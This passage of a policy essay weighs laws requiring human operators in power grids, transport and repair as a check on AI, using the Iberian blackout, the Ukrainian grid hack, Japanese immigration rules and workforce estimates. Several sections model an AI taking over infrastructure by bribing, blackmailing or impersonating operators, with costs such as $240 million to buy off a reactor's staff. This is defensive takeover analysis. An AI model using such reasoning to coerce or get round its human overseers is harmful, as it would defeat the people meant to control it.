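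The restart is a better test of what people on site contribute. A power plant needs electricity for its own pumps and controls before it can produce any. Operators therefore began with power from France and Morocco and with hydroelectric plants designed to start without outside help. They built up small separate grids, called islands, adding gas plants and customers a little at a time so that supply and demand stayed in balance. Then they joined the islands together. The Gobierno de España report gives most of this timetable:

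| Time | Progress in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:44 p.m. | Power arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 1:07 p.m. | First customers reconnected, at nearby Irun |
| 2:46 p.m. | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 3:14 p.m. | First thermal plant connected |
| 7:53 p.m. | Catalan and Basque islands joined |
| 10:30 p.m. | About half of demand restored |
| 4:00 a.m. | All transmission substations energized |
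| 7:00 a.m. | 99.95 percent of demand restored |

People directed the restart, but mostly from a distance. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations. Operators did not need someone at each substation, and a rule requiring them to wait for someone to arrive would have slowed the work.

Several local distribution companies, however, could not operate some of their substations remotely even after power had returned there, so crews had to drive out and switch the equipment by hand. Control centers also had trouble reaching the crews by phone or radio. The investigators concluded that both problems delayed the recovery. Recovery took longer in thinly populated areas partly because they have more substations, farther apart, for the same demand.

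Some of the plants that were supposed to start by themselves could not run steadily until power reached them from another electrical island. The government withheld the details from the public version of its report, so it is unclear whether more staff at those plants would have helped. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the European experts want compulsory tests of such plants every three years.

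CCOO, a large Spanish union, argues in *El 28A evidencia un sistema sostenido por el sobreesfuerzo de sus plantillas* that the grid depends on overworked staff. The official findings on the cause of the 28 April blackout concern voltage control, so they give this claim little support. The argument is stronger for the recovery, which would have taken longer with fewer crews. Crews would also have mattered more in a longer blackout, because remote control and phone networks run on backup batteries when the power is out. Many of these last only hours, and someone has to visit each site whose battery runs out.

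### When an intruder has the controls

The Spanish investigators found no sign of a cyberattack in the blackout, but operators in Ukraine have faced an opponent who had taken over their network. In December 2015, hackers broke into three distribution companies there and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to some 225,000 customers. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across their own screens and could not regain control.

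The companies sent crews to the substations, switched the equipment to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. Most customers had power again within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the devices that carried remote commands, so the companies ran some substations manually for months.

Staff were in the Ukrainian control rooms during the attack but could do little from their desks. Crews restored power because they could disconnect the equipment from remote control, see whether a breaker was open, and still knew how to run the system by hand. A company that had relied on automation for decades might have the manual switches but too few people who had practiced using them.

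### Which posts a mandate could keep

Reserving control-room decisions for people would require few workers. The United States has perhaps 1,000 such posts on its high-voltage grid, and a country the size of Spain would need at most a few hundred, even counting distribution companies. People already fill these posts, so a law could fix their number before companies merge more centers or hand the work to AI. The Iberian blackout is a reason to exempt emergency actions that must happen within seconds.

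Putting staff back into substations would be far more expensive. Spain had to restore 680 substations after the blackout, according to Carbon Brief. Keeping one person in each around the clock would take about 3,400 workers, more than the roughly 2,500 employed by Red Eléctrica's entire parent group. Thousands of smaller distribution substations would also need staff. The law would bring back a job that power companies eliminated decades ago, and most of the people hired for it would have nothing to do on a normal day.

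Mobile crews would require far fewer workers. If Spain required a two-person crew on duty for every 20 of those 680 substations, it would need 34 crews, or 68 posts, which would take about 340 workers to fill. Grid companies already employ many of these workers. In a national emergency, each crew would have 20 substations to visit, so the law would need to set the order of visits.

Such a mandate would also have to protect the crews' ability to take over. Many substations have a switch that blocks remote commands to a breaker, so that only someone on site can operate it. The switch costs little, but in some newer substations it works partly through software, which an intruder might be able to change.

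## Who may be hired: immigration, citizenship and security clearance

Spain could staff mobile substation crews with a few hundred people, but a mandate for human truck or train drivers would require far more. Countries running out of young workers could recruit abroad, as far as their immigration laws allow. But citizenship rules and background checks keep some of those recruits, and some citizens, out of the most sensitive posts.

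### Japan's visa for drivers and railway workers

Japan created the Specified Skilled Worker visa in 2019 for industries that could not find enough workers at home. In March 2024 it added road transport, railways and two other industries, partly because officials expected the new limit on drivers' overtime to worsen the shortage, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. The basic version lasts up to five years. It now covers 19 fields, including construction work on utility lines but not the operation of power plants or grids.

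The government caps the number of visas in each field. It estimates how many workers the field will lack by fiscal 2028, subtracts the jobs it expects higher productivity to save and the people it expects employers to recruit in Japan, and leaves the rest to foreigners. The official policies for road transport and railways give these figures, and the last row comes from an Immigration Services Agency table:

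| | Road transport | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortage | 288,000 | 20,500 |
| Covered by higher productivity | 143,000 | 2,400 |
| Covered by recruitment in Japan | 123,000 | 14,100 |
| Left for foreign workers | 22,100 | 4,000 |
| Foreign workers on the visa, March 2026 | 333 | 59 |

The railway figure includes 1,100 places in a program that starts in April 2027. Yamaguchi's *Creation of “Employment for Skill Development Program”* describes how this program will replace Japan's technical internships.

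Even if employers filled every road transport place under the cap, foreigners on this visa would make up only 1.4 percent of the 1.59 million drivers Japan expects to need. The cap will not rise automatically if productivity and domestic recruitment fall short of forecasts and the shortage grows.

The caps on drivers and railway workers have hardly mattered so far because so few people have come. Road transport had 10 foreign workers on the visa in June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice, and 151 that December. Drivers still fill only 1.5 percent of the places allowed under their cap, compared with about half across all fields.

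Daiwa Institute of Research (2025) found that language was the difficulty employers mentioned most often in hiring foreigners. Truck drivers need basic everyday Japanese, at a level called N4. Bus and taxi drivers normally need N3, the next level up, because they deal with passengers. The transport ministry has relaxed this rule. According to its summary of the visa, a driver with N4 may now carry passengers on taxis and scheduled buses if a Japanese-speaking colleague rides along. The ministry suggests retired drivers for this role. But the vehicle then needs two people, so the change does little for the shortage until the driver passes the N3 test. On some islands and remote peninsulas, bus drivers with N4 may work alone if the company has equipment for emergencies.

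Railways require drivers, conductors and signal staff to have Japanese at level N3, but people who maintain track, trains and electrical equipment need only the easier N4. The entry test is not the main barrier, since 98 of 113 recruits passed it after about four weeks of training organized by JR East.

A foreign truck driver may spend up to six months in Japan getting a license before the five-year visa begins, and a bus or taxi driver up to a year. Asia News Network's *Crisis in Japan as country relies on foreign workers* (2026) followed three Vietnamese recruits who arrived in late January and were due to start driving trucks by the end of the year. Their employer's parent company, Yamato, plans to hire up to 500 Vietnamese drivers over five years, and its competitor SBS wants about 1,800 foreign drivers within ten. Foreign workers at Narita airport may now drive cargo vehicles beside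 the aircraft without a Japanese license, which saves them about six months, according to The Star's *Narita airport allows foreign cargo vehicle drivers without Japan licences* (2026).

Trucking companies have not fully tried the alternative of raising pay. According to the road transport policy, average pay in Japan rose by 7.8 percent between 2021 and 2024, but pay for drivers of small and medium trucks rose by only 1.4 percent. Taxi drivers' pay rose by 49 percent, and the number of women driving taxis grew by more than a third. Even with higher pay, taxi companies still had 3.5 openings for every applicant in 2024.

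### Japan's new limits on immigration

Japan had 4.13 million foreign residents at the end of 2025, or 3.35 percent of its population, according to the Immigration Services Agency. Public support for admitting more foreign workers has fallen below 60 percent, and more than a third of people are opposed (Tuoi Tre News, *Support for more foreign workers in Japan falls below 60%*, 2026).

The government has become stricter too. In January 2026 it capped the skilled-worker visa and the new training program at a combined 1.23 million or so workers through fiscal 2028 (Jiji Press, *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028*, 2026). The cap for road transport fell from 24,500 to 22,100. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government also intends to decide by the end of March 2027 how many foreigners may live and work in Japan (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für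 die Einwanderung von Ausländern*, 2026).

Restaurants were the first large employers to reach their limit on foreign workers. Japan's immigration agency stopped approving new workers for them on April 13, 2026, as the total approached 50,000, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Specified Skilled Workers Hit Record 390,296* (2026). By November the halt was hurting restaurants outside the big cities, according to the headline of *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026). But the government plans an emergency exception from April 2027 for kitchens in hospitals, welfare facilities and schools, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026). Employers legally required to staff power plants or railways could probably make an equally strong case for one.

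Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for policy on foreigners, wants a lower cap on foreign workers in the long run because AI may soon take over many tasks, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte*. That reasoning would conflict with a rule requiring human operators, because Japan would be admitting fewer workers in the expectation that machines would do their jobs, while prohibiting machines from doing them.

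### South Korea and Germany

South Korea's main visa for less-skilled workers, the E-9, mostly serves factories, farms, fishing boats and building sites. The government cut its yearly quota from 165,000 in 2024 to 130,000 in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026, after employers left many places unused. The city of Seoul asked in 2024 to hire neighborhood bus drivers on this visa, but the national government was reluctant.

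Germany has a larger supply of foreign workers, because citizens of other EU countries can work there without a visa. Since 2020 it has also made it easier for skilled workers from outside the EU to immigrate. Its Institute for Employment Research estimates that the country needs net immigration of about 400,000 people a year to keep its workforce from shrinking. Language limits recruitment in Germany too, because EU law requires train drivers to speak the language of the network they drive on at about the same level as Japan's N3.

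### Posts reserved for citizens

A citizenship rule excludes foreigners even if they speak the language well and can pass a background check. The FAA, for instance, hires only US citizens as air traffic controllers. The United States also bars noncitizens from most federal jobs, largely regardless of the risks of the particular post. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down this bar because the civil service agency had imposed it on its own authority. President Ford restored it by executive order three months later.

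Japan's controllers are also civil servants and must be citizens. They have to apply before they turn 30 or shortly afterward. The Cabinet Secretariat lists plans to raise the residence requirement for naturalization from five years to ten, in principle. Someone who moved to Japan at 22 would then become eligible for citizenship at 32, too late to apply as a controller. Together, these rules would close the job to most people who immigrate as adults.

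European countries show that safety does not require such a bar. A controller licensed in one EU country can have the license recognized in another, but still has to learn the local airspace and sometimes the local language.

### Background checks

Most mandated posts are open to at least some foreigners who can pass a background check:

| Post or system | Who may apply | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
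| US nuclear plants | Anyone legally allowed to work there | Past jobs, credit, criminal record, psychological assessment, drugs and alcohol |
| US grid control centers | Anyone legally allowed to work there | Identity and seven years of criminal history |
| US ports | Citizens, permanent residents and some visa holders | Criminal record, immigration status and terrorism watch lists |
| British Security Check | People with, normally, five years' residence in Britain | Criminal, financial and security-service records |
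| Japanese economic security clearance | Anyone whose employer needs access to protected information | Seven topics, including espionage links, crime, debt, drugs and mental health |

The checks differ most in what happens afterward. American nuclear plants test staff for drugs at random and train them to watch one another for strange behavior. Grid companies need to repeat their criminal check only every seven years. Each grid company also decides which convictions matter, so a control-room operator could fail at one and pass at another.

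Port workers who need to enter secure areas unescorted must have a Transportation Worker Identification Credential. It costs about $124 and lasts five years. Some cards arrive within two weeks, but the Transportation Security Administration advises people to apply at least 60 days before they need one.

Britain's Security Check, which many jobs at nuclear sites require, normally takes up to 25 working days. The more intrusive Developed Vetting includes an interview and has a target of 95 days. It normally requires ten years' residence, because officials may be unable to check someone's history abroad. Officials can make exceptions, but the residence test would exclude most recent immigrants, even though it is not a citizenship rule. If Japan adopted a five-year test, almost everyone on its basic skilled-worker visa would have to leave just as they qualified.

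Japan's clearance system, which took effect in May 2025, protects government information about essential infrastructure and supply chains. Officials investigate employees only with their consent, and they ask about the nationality of close relatives. A clearance lasts up to ten years. The law does not require every plant or grid operator to have one, so requiring vetted operators would take a further rule.

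Few of these agencies publish refusal rates for operators. At American nuclear plants, roughly 1 percent of applicants fail the pre-access drug and alcohol test. The test excludes more people than that, because many who expect to fail never apply. In a 2023 federal survey, about a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 25 reported using marijuana in the past month.

### From 1,000 residents to 122 controllers

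The following example estimates how many of 1,000 American residents aged 18 to 64 could become air traffic controllers. It assumes that 10 percent are not citizens and that 10 percent of the citizens would fail vetting. The vetting figure is a guess, but Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 8 percent of American adults had a felony conviction. People aged 18 to 30 make up about 28 percent of the group, and 54 percent of trainees eventually qualify, as in the earlier calculation for the FAA.

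| Step | Share removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 |
| Remove noncitizens | 10% | 900 |
| Remove people who would fail vetting | 10% | 810 |
| Remove people aged 31 or over | 72% | 227 |
| Remove people who would fail training | 46% | 122 |

The true number would be much lower, because FAA trainees have already passed an aptitude test and most residents do not want the job, but the example is useful for comparing the rules. Either admitting noncitizens or abolishing vetting would raise the total from 122 to 136. Letting people start until they turned 41 would raise it to about 214 if older trainees did as well as younger ones. They have tended to do worse, which is partly why the FAA keeps its age limit.

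In Japan, a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share of working-age people, perhaps 4 or 5 percent. But foreign residents probably make up close to a tenth of people in their twenties, the group employers most need to recruit for mandated posts that require long training.

### Trustworthy operators or more operators

Operators who are supposed to stop an AI system from taking over a power grid need to be hard for it to bribe, blackmail or replace with an impostor, which is a reason to vet them strictly. But strict vetting also reduces the number of operators, and a small group is easier to coerce than a large one.

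Basic checks on 100,000 workers, at the price of a port card, would cost about $12 million every five years. An American top-secret investigation costs around $5,000, so investigating the same workforce would cost about $500 million. In early 2025, top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. That wait matters little for a nuclear operator who will train for two years anyway, but employers could lose truck drivers, who could find other jobs in a week.

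Vetting also misses people who become dangerous later. In August 2014 someone drained the oil from the turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, and the damage kept the reactor shut until December. Investigators suspected an insider but never identified the culprit. The plant's owner then required people to enter some sensitive areas in pairs. Pairing protects against a single bad employee without anyone having to predict who it will be, but adding a second person to a round-the-clock post takes about five more workers.

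Existing checks look for debts, crimes and foreign connections. Debt may be a sign that someone is open to a bribe, but none of the checks tests how easily a persuasive AI could convince them. An employer may also never meet an operator who works remotely. In one case, an accomplice in Arizona helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies under stolen identities. An AI that could imitate a face and voice might try the same thing, so a mandate that allowed remote operation would need to require repeated in-person identity checks.

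### Ways to widen the pool

The United States is trying to speed up clearances by checking workers' records continuously instead of fully reinvestigating them every five or ten years. Agencies are also supposed to accept one another's clearances. American nuclear plants already share their screening records, so a contractor who moves between plants does not have to repeat the full screening. These measures save time without changing who is eligible.

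Governments can also recruit people they have already vetted. Japan's transport ministry has an agreement with the defense ministry to introduce retiring members of the armed forces to trucking, bus, taxi and railway companies. These recruits could fill posts quickly, but many retire from the military in their mid-fifties, so they could not fill them for long.

Another option is to hire citizens of friendly countries. Australia opened its armed forces to permanent residents from New Zealand in 2024 and from Britain, Canada and the United States in 2025. A similar rule for grid or airport operators would replace a citizenship requirement with a list of countries whose records the government trusts.

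If Japan used such a list, it would exclude most of the workers who come from abroad. At the end of 2025, 41 percent of workers on the basic skilled-worker visa were Vietnamese, 23 percent were Indonesian and 12 percent were from Myanmar, according to the Ministry of Justice. Filipinos, whose country has close defense ties with Japan, made up 9 percent. Japan's richer partners, such as South Korea and much of Europe, are also short of young workers.

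Japan could instead let foreigners start in posts that need only a basic check and move to sensitive ones after several years of residence. The more advanced version of its skilled-worker visa has no limit on how long people may stay, so holders would have time to build a record that officials could check. About 8,000 people held it at the end of 2025. This approach would require the government to want them to stay, and it is currently making permanent residence harder to get.

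## How many workers human chokepoints would require

The effect of these limits on hiring depends on how many posts a mandate covers. Reserving the control rooms of the American power system for people would require about 43,000 workers, roughly one in every 4,000 people in the labor force. A mandate that also covered transport, repair, mining and chip production would require about 4.5 million, or one in every 38.

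### From posts to people

A simple formula gives the number of workers:

workers = posts × hours to be covered ÷ hours one person works in a year

A post that someone must fill around the clock has 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year to cover, so the answer depends on how much each person works:

| Working year | Hours | Workers per round-the-clock post |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week, no time off | 2,080 | 4.2 |
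| 40 hours a week, six weeks away | 1,840 | 4.8 |
| Average American private-sector job | 1,790 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear operator who also trains regularly | 1,500 | 5.8 |

The third row uses the average work week of 34.4 hours, including part-time workers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Five workers per post is a fair round number for most jobs. Full-time employees in Japan work about 2,050 hours a year, so 4.3 of them would be enough to fill a post.

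Employers also have to replace the people who leave:

recruits a year = workers × share who leave each year ÷ share of recruits who qualify

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* lists 43,700 of these jobs in 2025 and projects about 3,400 openings a year, so roughly 8 percent of the workforce leaves annually. If a fifth of recruits failed their training, employers would need to hire 4,250 a year to fill those openings. If every operator stayed for 40 years, only about 1,100 would leave each year, so persuading people to stay could help as much as training more.

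Heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation faster. In *Projected job openings in occupations typically requiring some postsecondary education, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 237,600 openings a year, equal to about 11 percent of the drivers. That is far below the 90 percent turnover at some trucking companies because the Bureau doesn't count drivers who move from one employer to another.

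### Three scopes

The American figures below come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which counts employees in May 2025 but not the self-employed, such as truckers who own their trucks.

| Scope | Workers covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | Power plant operators and grid dispatchers | 43,000 |
| Transport | Pilots | 151,000 |
| | Air traffic controllers | 23,000 |
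| | Rail workers, including train crews | 108,000 |
| | Heavy-truck drivers | 2,062,000 |
| | Dockworkers | about 70,000 |
| Upkeep and supply | Repairers of industrial machinery, power and telephone lines, cooling systems, trucks, aircraft and heavy equipment | 1,843,000 |
| | Mining, oil and gas workers | 211,000 |
| | Chip-making technicians | 31,000 |

The survey has no category for dockworkers, so 70,000 is the approximate number covered by union contracts on the East, Gulf and West Coasts. The chip figure leaves out engineers and the many people in Taiwan who make chips for American companies.

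Japan's official categories are broader. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training counts 2.14 million people in transport and machine operation in 2025, a group that includes train drivers and power plant operators but also taxi drivers and crane operators. About 850,000 of them drive trucks. The other transport jobs on the American list probably employ about 130,000 people in Japan.

The estimate assumes that the number of control room operators is proportional to electricity generation, so Japan needs a little under a quarter as many as the United States. It assumes that upkeep and supply require the same share of the labor force in both countries. Japan has few mines but many factories that make materials and equipment for chip plants.

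Each row of the next table includes the workers in the rows above it. The American labor force was 170.7 million in October 2026. Japan's was 69.7 million in March, the sum of the employed and unemployed people reported in *統計メールニュース No.1857* (2026), a newsletter from Japan's Statistics Bureau (総務省統計局).

| Mandate | United States | Share of labor force | Japan | Share of labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
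| Control rooms only | 43,000 (14,000 to 282,000) | 0.03% (0.01 to 0.16%) | 10,000 (3,000 to 100,000) | 0.01% (under 0.01 to 0.14%) |
| Plus transport | 2.5 million (0.6 to 3.7 million) | 1.4% (0.3 to 2.2%) | 1.0 million (0.2 to 2.2 million) | 1.4% (0.3 to 3.1%) |
| Plus upkeep and supply | 4.5 million (1.5 to 10 million) | 2.7% (0.9 to 5.9%) | 1.8 million (0.6 to 4.8 million) | 2.6% (0.9 to 6.8%) |

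The ranges reflect how broadly a legislature might write the rules. At the low end, the control-room rule covers only grid dispatchers and nuclear operators, the transport rule covers one truck driver in ten (an allowance for fuel and other dangerous cargo), and the repair rule covers only industrial machinery, power lines and substations. At the high end, the rules also cover water works, refineries, delivery vans and all repair jobs, including bicycle repair. The Japanese figures are rougher than the American ones and could easily be off by a third.

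Truck drivers make up 84 percent of the second American total, so the decision about trucks matters more than all the other transport decisions combined.

### What a shrinking workforce changes

Nearly all these people already have these jobs, so a mandate would not immediately require Japan to find another 1.8 million workers. It would stop employers from letting current workers go as machines improve, and would require employers to replace those who retire.

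If Japan's labor force shrank by 26 percent by 2050, in line with its working-age population, and the number of posts stayed the same, the broadest mandate would require 3.5 percent of the labor force, up from 2.6 percent. The control-room mandate would still require about 0.02 percent. If machines could do half of the work under the broadest mandate by 2040, the rule would keep 900,000 people in jobs they could otherwise leave. That equals about 8 percent of the 11 million workers that the Recruit Works Institute expects Japan to lack that year. The mandate would noticeably worsen the shortage, but most of the predicted gap would exist without it.

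Recruitment is a more serious problem than the total number of workers needed. If people in mandated jobs stayed for 40 years, employers would need about 46,000 recruits a year, or 6 percent of the roughly 740,000 fifteen-year-olds Japan will have in 2038. If 10 percent left each year and a fifth of recruits failed to qualify, employers would need about 230,000 a year, or 31 percent. Many recruits would be older people changing careers, so the second figure exaggerates the demand for school leavers. But it shows that a broad mandate with poor pay and night shifts could fail in Japan even though the same mandate with good jobs might survive.

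### How many people does AI depend on?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, which would be around 1 percent of the world's labor force. The estimates above are compatible with that guess. The broadest mandate covers about 2.7 percent of American workers, but they serve the whole economy, and AI needs only some of the trucks and repair crews. On the other hand, the mandate leaves out most factory and construction workers, as well as the farmers who feed everyone else.

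Nobody has properly counted how many workers human chokepoints would require. In the *Asterisk* interview, Cotra called for a detailed map of AI production, showing what people and robots do at each step and how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She would then track how that number changes. She thinks it matters greatly whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because a small group is easier to coerce or win over.

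Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while robots still need human help, mostly because the work is spread across many places. If a machine at a Chilean mine can do 99 percent of a job, someone still has to be at that mine for the remaining 1 percent, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings elsewhere. He expects such cases across a modern economy to require far more than thousands of workers, though he doesn't know whether the number is millions or hundreds of millions.

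Cotra's estimate of thousands of workers assumes that there are millions of robots and that people do the remaining tasks, as they do in the most automated factories. Lee's objection applies most strongly to an AI that tries to keep the whole modern economy running. An AI that tried only to keep itself running might abandon most products and places and then need fewer people. It would still need chips eventually, and their supply chain is one of the most widely spread.

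The workers' skill matters as well as their number. Cotra asks how much expertise the remaining workers would need, and how much an AI could supply by directing them. A strike by 10,000 repair specialists is powerful because nobody can replace them quickly. If an AI could talk any healthy adult through the same repairs, it could replace the strikers with any 10,000 healthy adults willing to do the work.

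### Narrow and broad mandates

A narrow mandate needs few workers and costs little, even in a country whose population is shrinking. Japan could staff its control rooms with about one worker in 7,000 and raise their pay substantially without noticeably increasing electricity bills. But an AI would have to win over very few people. Each post takes five workers to staff around the clock, so only about 8,600 of America's 43,000 operators and dispatchers are on duty at any moment.

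An AI would not need all of them, either. A 1,000-megawatt reactor, enough for a very large data center, has about 24 licensed operators. If machines did every other job there, paying each remaining worker $10 million would cost $240 million, while a data center of that size costs tens of billions. Offering the same to everyone under the broadest American mandate would cost $45 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Bribing one in ten would still cost $4.5 trillion, and at least some of those 450,000 people would report the offer.

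Workers are also easier to replace when there are few of them. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid robots, it could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing them. Robots being unreliable and expensive protects a human job only when the AI needs a great many of them. A chokepoint of a few hundred control-room jobs could therefore disappear years before robots were good enough to replace truckers or mechanics.

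Broad mandates are much harder to subvert, but they cover millions of posts, so thousands of employers would want an exemption, and a labor shortage would give them a sympathetic reason to ask for one. A government short of drivers might loosen the trucking rule and then find it hard to refuse the next industry.

A mandate can provide much of this protection without covering millions of workers. The United States employs about 131,000 power-line repairers and 21,000 people who repair equipment in power plants and substations. Adding them to the control-room staff gives about 195,000 workers, or 0.11 percent of the labor force. They work in every part of the country, and many have to travel to the equipment. Even if an AI had bought off the control-room staff, it would still depend on the repair crews after every storm. Japan would need perhaps 50,000 to 80,000 people. This probably provides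 more protection per worker than a trucking mandate does, because a company can send goods by another route but has to repair a power line on site.

Companies can escape a mandate of any size by moving, however. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if one American state used regulation to keep robots out, companies would build in the next one, and that even if the United States and China reached an agreement, someone would still have to police every other country. Companies can also avoid a rule without moving. A mandate for the public grid would not apply to a data center with its own gas turbines or microreactor, so it would have to cover private power plants as well.

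### Could displaced office workers fill the posts?

The strongest objection to worrying about demography is that AI will make office workers redundant long before robots can do physical work. A country would then have plenty of people for the posts its rules require humans to fill, even with a low birth rate. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses the same argument to predict that tasks only humans can do would barely slow an automated economy, because workers freed from other tasks could take them on. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers.

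Employment figures support the objection. The United States has 17.8 million office and administrative support workers. Replacing 10 percent of the workers under the broadest mandate each year would take about 450,000 people. If AI displaced one office support worker in ten, that would free enough people to fill those vacancies for almost four years. Japan has 14.5 million clerical workers, almost seven times as many as it has in transport and machine operation.

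So far, few of these people are available. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, and only 2.6 percent among graduates aged 25 and over. Professional and business services, which include many office jobs, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. In November the country lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. One economist in Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, concluded that "few idle folks are available to put to work." Another, in Carbonaro (2026), *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, attributed the tight market partly to aging and lower immigration.

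There are some signs of displacement. Insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row by November, and the information sector, which includes publishing and software companies, lost 33,000 jobs from August to October. These losses are small beside the 17.8 million, and the figures do not establish that AI caused them. Official forecasters do not expect a large surplus of workers either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that the economy will add 5.9 million jobs by 2035. But these projections rely heavily on past trends, and AI has advanced so quickly that they could be wrong.

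Japan's labor market has even less slack. Unemployment was 2.4 percent in July 2026, down from 2.7 percent in March, when the number of unemployed people had been rising for eight months, according to Shimane Prefecture's summary of the national labor force survey. In July, 1.69 million people were unemployed nationwide, fewer than the 1.8 million that the broadest mandate would cover.

If AI does displace office workers in large numbers, pay would attract some of them to mandated jobs and put off others:

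| American occupation | Median pay, May 2025 | Usual time to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | about $47,000 | |
| Business and financial occupations | about $83,000 | |
| Heavy-truck driver | about $59,000 | Weeks to a few months |
| Industrial machinery mechanic | about $65,000 | A year or more |
| Power-line repairer | about $95,000 | Three or four years |
| Power plant operator or dispatcher | about $105,000 | Several years |

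A clerk who became a truck driver would earn about a quarter more, and one who became a grid dispatcher would more than double their pay. Neither job normally requires a degree. A financial analyst earning $83,000 would take a 29 percent pay cut to drive a truck, and might wait for another office job instead.

The best-paid jobs take the longest to learn. Binder's automated economy doubles its output roughly every year, so it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. An accountant who started a line repairer's apprenticeship when AI took over accounting would qualify just as the spare labor ran out. Training places are also limited, because experienced workers have to leave their posts to teach. Age limits exclude most career changers from some jobs, such as air traffic control in the United States.

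Japan would also have to change who does these jobs. According to the same institute, women hold about 61 percent of clerical jobs but only about 5 percent of those in transport and machine operation, and an even smaller share of those in construction and mining. The growing number of women who drive taxis suggests that this can change when conditions improve, but taxi companies raised pay by about half over the same period.

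Displaced workers would have other offers too. Binder expects the early years of full automation to bring an investment boom, in which companies compete for construction workers and factories may hire more people than before. The expansion of AI is already increasing demand for some of the same skills. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a federal guide to occupations, projects that employment of power-line repairers will grow much faster than average, while control-room employment declines.

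If displacement comes, the objection is therefore probably right about truck driving and other jobs that people can learn within a year. It is much weaker for control rooms and skilled repair, which matter more as chokepoints. A government that wanted to use displaced office workers in those jobs would have to start training them several years before they lost their old ones.

More applicants would not necessarily protect a mandate from repeal. Displaced workers would hold down wages, making it cheaper to keep a person at the post. But an AI able to replace accountants could probably also watch a control room cheaply, so the employer would save more by removing the person. If a dispatcher's post costs $600,000 a year to fill and software costs $500,000, the mandate costs the employer $100,000 a year. If wages then fell by a tenth and the price of the software by nine-tenths, the mandate would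 cost $490,000 a year.

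## Which countries would find mandates most costly and least credible

A government that promises to keep requiring human dispatchers when the rule costs little may regret the promise if those costs rise. Employers can anticipate this, so some may wait for the mandate to lapse instead of obeying it.

### Why governments break promises they meant

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how even a well-meaning and far-sighted government can end up breaking its word. Their example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem, because once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. But if the government always allowed copying, there would soon be few new inventions.

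In their simplest model, the government chooses a policy now, π₁, and another later, π₂. People make a decision in each period, x₁ and x₂, and their first decision depends on what they expect π₂ to be. S measures how well society does. If the government waits and then picks the best available π₂, it solves

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

That leaves out the effect of π₂ on what people did earlier. The best plan adds a term for it:

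∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0

By the time π₂ takes effect, x₁ is in the past, so the government has no reason to count the extra term. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because people expect bad policy from greedy rulers or divided societies, but Kydland and Prescott found it in a society of identical households.

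Suppose the law requires every new power plant to have a control room and manual controls, which give the public $100 million worth of safety. They cost $20 million to build in from the start and $200 million to add later, so the requirement is worthwhile only before the plant is built. If an owner ignores it, the government grants an exemption because rebuilding the plant would cost more than the safety is worth. Owners who expect this never build the control room, and the public loses a net benefit of $80 million. A labor shortage makes the exemption more likely, because the rebuilt plant would also need operators who are hard to find.

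The remedy in this example is to enforce the rule before anyone spends the money, as the NRC does by reviewing a reactor's staffing before licensing it.

### What can bind a government

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that departures from them are obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. A similar delay would stop a government from repealing a mandate during one bad winter. However, they allowed an exception for emergencies, and employers who couldn't staff their control rooms would claim that the shortage was an emergency.

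Independent agencies can also help. Many countries let central banks set interest rates so that politicians cannot cut them before an election, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to bank regulation. But an agency protects a mandate only if its legal duties include the mandate's purpose. The NRC, for example, can require fewer operators at a reactor that cools itself and still meet its duty to prevent accidents, even if the operators it no longer requires were a useful check on AI.

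A treaty gives other governments grounds to object when one of them drops a rule. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, requires ships to carry a document stating their minimum safe crew, which inspectors in foreign ports can check. But the country where the ship is registered sets that minimum, so a treaty of this kind can be a weak check on how many crew a country requires.

The most dependable defenders of a rule are often those who would lose from its repeal. They include workers whose jobs depend on it and companies that can comply more easily than their competitors, such as Japan's single-office travel agencies. Employers can buy such groups out, as the dockworkers' history shows.

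### Measuring cost

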